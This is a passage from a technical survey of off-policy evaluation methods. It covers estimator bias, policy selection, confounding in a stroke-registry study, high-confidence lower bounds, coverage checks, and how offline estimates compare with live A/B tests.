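Some teams estimate the weights without estimating propensities. *Beyond IPS* (2026) does this for advertising systems that never recorded propensities. It runs each candidate policy on logged situations and trains a classifier to distinguish the candidate's advertisements from the logged ones. In the simplest version, with equal numbers of logged and target actions, the weight is p / (1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that the action came from the target. For "always C", the correct p is about 0.98, which gives a weight of 50. If the classifier outputs 0.97 instead, the weight is only 32, so calibration matters here as well. *Beyond IPS* calibrates the classifier on held-out data and caps the weights at 100. Lowering the cap to 20 or 10 hardly changed the error.

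### When the reward model is poor

The direct method's good results depend on its reward model. Li replaced the original model, a large ensemble of decision trees, with very shallow trees. On the simulated population, where rewards depend on people's characteristics in a complicated way, the direct method's median error rose from 0.036 to 0.099, well above the 0.058 of IPS. The doubly robust estimator's error rose only from 0.037 to 0.049. On two other sets of simulated outcomes, the weaker model did little harm, and the direct method remained the best or nearly the best. Li therefore recommends the doubly robust estimator when the quality of the reward model is uncertain. The evidence for this comes mainly from one simulated population, but when the model was good, the doubly robust estimator had only slightly more error than the direct method.

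Li also looked for a warning sign of poor reward models, similar to the effective sample size for poor overlap. The model's prediction error on held-out records did no better than chance (AUC 0.48). Unpredictable outcomes raise this error even when the model's average predictions are right, and a model can predict most records well while being wrong about people who rarely received the target's action. Li suggests checking the held-out error separately for treated and untreated people and comparing the estimates from several kinds of model.

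## From an offline estimate to a decision to deploy

A team usually compares several policies and deploys the one with the highest estimate. That estimate is likely to be too high, because chance errors that raise a policy's estimate also make the policy more likely to be chosen. Poor overlap makes these errors larger.

### Why the winning estimate is too high

Suppose ten actions are possible in a single situation and each has a mean reward of 0.5. The logging policy takes each of the first nine actions 11% of the time and the tenth 1% of the time. There are ten deterministic candidate policies, each of which always takes a different action, so they are equally good. With 1,000 records, IPS has a standard error of about 0.066 for the nine well-covered candidates and 0.22 for the tenth.

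Each of the ten estimates is unbiased, but the tenth candidate comes first about 31% of the time, compared with 10% if all the estimates were equally precise. Its estimate averages 0.76 when it comes first. When another candidate comes first, that candidate's estimate averages about 0.60.

Picking the tenth candidate does no harm here beyond the disappointment. But if its action were worth only 0.4, it would come first about 16% of the time, more often than any one of the nine better policies. Self-normalisation reduces all ten standard errors by roughly the same proportion, so it does not remove the tenth candidate's advantage.

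One remedy is to rank the candidates by the lower ends of their confidence intervals. With one-sided 95% limits, the tenth candidate in the original example would rank first only about 2% of the time. However, an excellent policy whose actions the log covers poorly would also seldom rank first.

Ranking by the estimates themselves can also favour well-covered policies, because chance can make a good policy's estimate too low as well as a poor policy's too high. In Li's benchmark, with three candidates, IPS chose the one that was easiest to evaluate about 1.8 times as often as that candidate was actually the best. With a larger set, the ratio rose to as much as 2.8. With about seven candidates and one shared log, IPS found the best policy 32% of the time and the direct method 34%, compared with about 15% for guessing. Li advises always ranking candidates on a shared log, since a candidate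 evaluated on a log that suits it has an unfair advantage.

### When the same records train and test the policy

A learning algorithm searches through far more than ten policies. If the team evaluates the learned policy on the same records it was learned from, the estimate tends to be too high, because the algorithm chose the policy partly for how well it happened to score on those records.

A common precaution is cross-fitting, which fits the reward model on one part of the log and applies it to another. This does not help if the policy itself has already seen all the records, and it can make matters worse. Suppose no situation occurs twice, the logging policy chooses between two actions by a fair coin toss, and every action succeeds half of the time. The learned policy repeats each logged action that succeeded and switches away from each one that failed. Its true value is 0.5, like that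 of any other policy. The doubly robust estimate depends on how the team fits the reward model:

- A model fitted to the same records has memorised the outcomes. It predicts 1 for each success and 0.5 for each action that the log did not try. Its errors on the successes are 0, so there is nothing to correct, and the estimate is the average of 1 and 0.5, or 0.75.
- A cross-fitted model predicts 0.5 everywhere. Each success is now 0.5 better than predicted and has a weight of 2, so it contributes 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5. The failures contribute 0.5, and the estimate is 1.

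The cross-fitted model is more accurate, but the doubly robust correction then adds back all of the apparent gain from choosing logged actions that succeeded by chance. If the team learns the policy from other records, the policy's choices cannot depend on which of these logged actions succeeded, and the estimate is 0.5 on average.

Li found the same pattern in data with known effects. The table shows the average error of the doubly robust estimate for a policy learned from the whole sample.

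| Data | Same records throughout | Reward model cross-fitted | Policy also learned on other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | +0.18 | +0.25 | +0.02 |
| IHDP, children with simulated outcomes | +0.24 | +0.28 | −0.02 |

The errors in the "same records" column are 24% and 7% of the policies' true values. Li repeated the experiment on six more sets of simulated outcomes. Cross-fitting only the reward model increased the bias in all eight cases, by 16% to 36%. Splitting the data at the level of the policy reduced the bias by 58% to 92%.

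Policy-level splitting, however, estimates the average performance of the learning procedure, not the performance of the policy that the team will deploy. The team learns a new policy for each part of the data and evaluates it on the records left out, but it deploys a policy learned from the full sample. The last column of the table suggests that the difference was small in two cases, but it could be large for an algorithm whose policies change a lot with the data. A team with plenty of records can avoid the issue by setting some aside for evaluation, learning one policy from the rest, and deploying that policy.

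Li found no optimistic bias worth correcting in the three randomised trials, and seven of the eight cases with known effects involve the same children. Li therefore advises teams to decide whether to split their data by where the policy came from, not by trying to detect the bias. If the policy came from separate data, they do not need to split again.

### The stroke registry study

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (August 2026) shows how convincing a wrong offline result can look. It uses a South Korean registry of 129,033 stroke patients from 20 hospitals, and its main analysis covers 44,894 of them, admitted after guidelines changed in 2018. The learned policies choose among six treatments, mostly combinations of statins and drugs that prevent blood clots, in the acute phase and again at discharge.

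The log covers the learned policy very poorly, with an effective sample size of 93.6 patients. The largest importance weight is 9.8 × 10¹⁴, which over two decisions requires propensities with a geometric mean of at most about three in 100 million. A sample of 44,894 patients is too small to establish such a low probability, so the weight mostly reflects how the propensity model extrapolates.

The study therefore relied on fitted Q evaluation, which needs no weights. With a standard reward based on disability three months after the stroke, the learned policy's estimated value was 0.0069 higher than the doctors'. When the reward also included a penalty for patients who got worse in the first 72 hours, the estimated gain was 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002. One point on the seven-level disability score equals 0.167 on this scale, so even the larger gain is only 0.06 of a point.

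For the standard reward, a doubly robust method with weights capped at 10 gave an estimate that differed from fitted Q evaluation's by 0.055, eight times the gain the team was trying to measure. Values read directly from the Q-learning model were even further off, at 5 to 131 times as large as the estimates from fitted Q evaluation.

The study next checked whether the gain came from treatment or from differences in how ill the patients were. A model that excluded treatment predicted each patient's disability from information recorded at admission and explained 70% of the variation. The new reward was the difference between actual and predicted disability.

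| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | 0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 |
| With a penalty for early deterioration | 0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| Disability relative to prediction | 0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 |
| Disability and deterioration relative to predictions | 0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 |
| Disability at one year | 0.0133 | 0.006 to 0.020 |
| One-year disability relative to prediction | −0.0004 | −0.005 to 0.004 |

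Subtracting a prediction made at admission should not change the gain. Both policies start with the same patients, so the subtraction changes the policies' true values by the same amount. The gain nearly disappeared, which suggests that fitted Q evaluation had counted differences in severity as effects of treatment. The three-month comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the subtraction, because the new reward also dropped separate terms for death and for near-complete recovery. The one-year rewards did not have those terms, and the gain at one year disappeared completely.

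The usual safeguards, an E-value and a correction for multiple tests, would not have caught this. An E-value measures how strongly an unrecorded cause would have to affect both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. The study calculated a high one, 18.37, for the gain of 0.0101, but the problem came from severity, which the registry recorded and the evaluation handled badly. The study also tried 14 rewards. After a correction for that many tests, the gain of 0.0101 would still be significant, though the gain of 0.0069 would not.

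Confounding and poor overlap are separate problems, although this study had both. Confounding means that something affects both the treatment and the outcome and the analysis does not fully account for it. Suppose that half of a hospital's patients look frail in a way that the chart does not record. With or without a certain drug, 50% of the frail patients and 90% of the others survive. Doctors give the drug to 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the others, so according to the charts, every patient had a 50% chance of treatment. We want to evaluate two policies, "always treat" and "never treat". For either policy, the average weight is 1, no weight exceeds 2, and the effective sample size is half of the log, so overlap looks excellent. Yet the estimated survival rate is 82% for "never treat" and 58% for "always treat", when the true rate is 70% for both.

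In the running example, the estimate for "always C" is unconfounded but rests on few relevant records. More data from the same source would fix that estimate, but not the hospital's error.

### Lower bounds on a policy's value

A team that mainly wants to avoid deploying something worse than its current policy can ask for a value that the new policy will almost certainly exceed. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, construct such a bound as follows:

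1. Rescale the total reward of each trajectory so that the worst possible total is 0 and the best is 1.
2. Multiply it by the trajectory's importance weight.
3. Replace every result above a chosen cap c by c. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's value.
4. Subtract an allowance for chance from the average of the capped results.

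If Y is the average of the n capped results and s² is their variance, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π) ≥ Y − √(2 s² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

The last term makes a cap necessary. Without one, c would have to be the largest possible weighted reward, even if it never appears in the log. Thomas and colleagues illustrate this with 100,000 simulated trajectories of 20 steps. The average weighted reward was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible one was about 10^9.4. Without a cap, the formula gave a lower bound of −129,703, and Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler formula, gave −5,831,000. With a cap of about 100, the bound was 0.154. The cap must not depend on the records used for the bound, so Thomas and colleagues choose it using a separate twentieth of the data.

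In the running example, a typical log of 1,000 records gives a 95% lower bound of 0.36 for "always B". The policy's true value is 0.5, but the bound is below the logging policy's 0.432, so the team could not be sure of an improvement. For "always C" the lower bound is −0.30, which is uninformative. As with clipped IPS, a lower cap does not help. The team would need about 3,300 records to show that "always B" beats the logging policy and about 12,400 to show the same for "always C", even though C is the better action.

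The lower bound remains valid when the log lacks some of the target's actions, but only because of the rescaling in step 1. IPS counts an unsupported action as 0, and after rescaling 0 is the worst possible reward, so the expected estimate cannot exceed the true value. The bound for "always D" is then 0, which is valid but uninformative. If the analyst codes failures as −1 and successes as 0 and skips the rescaling, every weighted reward for "always D" is 0. With a cap of 1, the formula would then give a lower bound of −0.009, although the true value is −0.5. An interval around a doubly robust estimate also lacks this protection.

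Tighter bounds require further assumptions. According to *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, and analysts use normal approximations instead. The bootstrap is another approximation, which recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of the log. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) reports that the bootstrap can need about a tenth as much data as a strict bound. But resampling cannot produce a rare, heavily weighted record that the log lacks, so a bootstrap bound is least reliable where overlap is poor.

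*Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* instead derives a penalty that depends on the mismatch between the policies. It requires only that the average squared weight be finite. For rewards between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, the penalty is about 4.4 divided by the square root of the large-sample effective sample size, which gives 0.26 for "always B" and 0.97 for "always C". An effective sample size of 20 cannot support a guarantee because the penalty is then almost as large as the entire reward range.

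Other refinements replace the trajectory weights with assumptions about future rewards. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) reports that the bound of Thomas and colleagues stayed near 0 at every sample size in its experiments, and suggests that a tight bound could take 10 million trajectories. The paper's own bound, which assumes a limit on how fast the value can change between similar states and actions, rose from −0.13 to 0.85 on a relative scale as the data grew. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) also obtains tighter bounds, but assumes that the true value function belongs to a class chosen by the analyst. If these assumptions fail for actions that the log lacks, the stated confidence level is no longer guaranteed.

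### Checking coverage before value

A selection rule can also discard poorly covered policies before comparing the values of the rest. In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for policies that set mechanical ventilators, using records of 12,572 intensive-care patients. They trained a model of which combinations of patient state and ventilator settings occur in the data, and scored each policy's coverage as the average log-likelihood of its choices under this model. For each learning algorithm, they kept the 10% of saved policies with the highest coverage, then selected the one with the highest value under fitted Q evaluation.

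| Learned policy | Coverage score | Estimated gain over clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| HybridIQL | −0.38 | 1.93 |
| FactoredCQL | −28.53 | 3.41 |
| HybridEDAC | −38.13 | 5.81 |

The learned policies with higher estimated values have worse coverage. This could mean that the best treatment is far from what clinicians do, or that fitted Q evaluation overestimates the value of treatments that are rare in the records. The records are not enough to determine which. Yousuf and colleagues consider HybridIQL the most likely to be adopted because its choices are closest to those of the clinicians.

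The study's filter has a weakness because it keeps the best-covered tenth of each algorithm's policies, however poor their coverage. All three learned policies in the table passed it. A fixed minimum would be safer, although someone would have to choose it. The study also shows that comparing overall frequencies is not enough. Clinicians and the learned policies chose similar ranges of tidal volume, the amount of air per breath, but the policies gave these volumes to different patients than clinicians did. As a result, the coverage score for that setting alone was −11.77 for HybridIQL and −167.77 for HybridEDAC.

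A team can also improve coverage during training by penalising the new policy for departing from the logging policy. Karampatziakis and colleagues did this with new versions of Microsoft's support chatbot, which raised the effective sample size as much as fivefold without much effect on the average reward.

### How offline estimates compare with live tests

*Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* (Egg, 2025) compares four offline estimates with the result of each live test the payments company completed over a year. Adyen's system adjusts the details of a card payment to make the bank more likely to approve it. Its models normally choose these adjustments deterministically, but the system explores on a share of its traffic, and Egg took the propensities from that share.

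| Estimator | Weekly correlation with live results |
|---|---|
| IPS | above 0.8 |
| Self-normalised IPS | above 0.8 |
| Doubly robust | about 0 |
| Direct method | negative |

This is almost the reverse of Li's ranking, in which the direct method did best and IPS worst when the true values were known. Egg suggests that the reward model did not capture how banks respond, and that the log was large enough to offset the usual high variance of IPS, most of which disappeared after about a million transactions. The doubly robust result is still puzzling. The propensities were presumably right, since IPS did well, and with correct propensities a bad reward model should add variance but not bias.

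Estimates can correlate highly with live results without being close to them. If every estimate were twice the live result, the correlation would be 1. Egg reports correlations but not the size of the errors, so the results support using IPS to decide which policies to test next, but not to predict how much a policy will earn. Adyen uses IPS as a filter before live tests. Egg argues that wrongly discarding a good policy is a more serious mistake than letting a bad one through, because a live test will catch the bad one.

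Live tests are also noisy. At Adyen, 58% of them were flat or inconclusive. Konishi (2026) finds in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* that a live test can lead to the wrong choice of algorithm more often than an offline comparison. An offline comparison evaluates both policies on the same records, so many of the errors cancel, whereas a live test gives each policy its own users.

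Suppose two deterministic policies disagree in 5% of situations, and every action succeeds about half of the time. A live test with 500 users per policy estimates the difference between them with a standard error of 0.032. With a log of 1,000 records in which each of the two disputed actions has a propensity of 0.5, the standard error of the offline difference is 0.010, because the two policies' estimates cancel exactly in the other 95% of situations. If the propensities are 0.02 instead, the offline standard error is 0.050, and the live test is more precise. The advantage of evaluating both policies on the same log therefore depends on overlap in the situations where they disagree.

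*Δ-OPE* (2024) argues that companies should directly estimate the difference in value between the new policy and the current one, because the decision to deploy depends on whether the new policy is better. *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) reduces the uncertainty in another way, by combining several estimators. On a public recommendation dataset, this cut the standard error by more than half compared with the best single estimator. Neither method supplies rewards for actions missing from the log.

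### Deploying in stages

If an action is missing from the log and a trial is safe, the team can try the new policy on a small random share of users. Suppose the shop in the running example assigns 5% of its next 4,000 customers to "always D". About 200 of them get D, enough to estimate its renewal rate with a standard error of 0.035. At worst, no one given D would renew, and the shop would lose about 86 of the 1,728 renewals it could otherwise expect.

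Random assignment keeps the groups comparable, unlike switching every customer to D for a week. If the results are good, the shop can raise the share in steps, and each step adds records of the new policy's actions.

Thomas and colleagues show how a lower bound can guide deployment, using a simulator built from a large company's website data. The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per 20-step trajectory, and the new policy's true average was 0.086. After 2 million trajectories under the old policy, the 95% lower bound for the new one was 0.077, which showed an improvement but perhaps not one large enough to justify the cost of switching. After 3 million more, the bound was 0.0803. They then deployed the new policy, and after a million trajectories under it the bound was about 0.081, which supported keeping it.

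When a team repeats this process for one new policy after another, it has to account for the accumulated risk. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, describes an algorithm that has at most a δ chance of returning a policy that performs below a chosen floor. The paper originally stated that this chance stays below 2δ however many times the team repeats the procedure. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the limit to kδ for k rounds. With δ at 5%, the risk over ten rounds could therefore be as high as 50%. To keep the total risk at 5%, the team has to set δ to 0.5% in each round.
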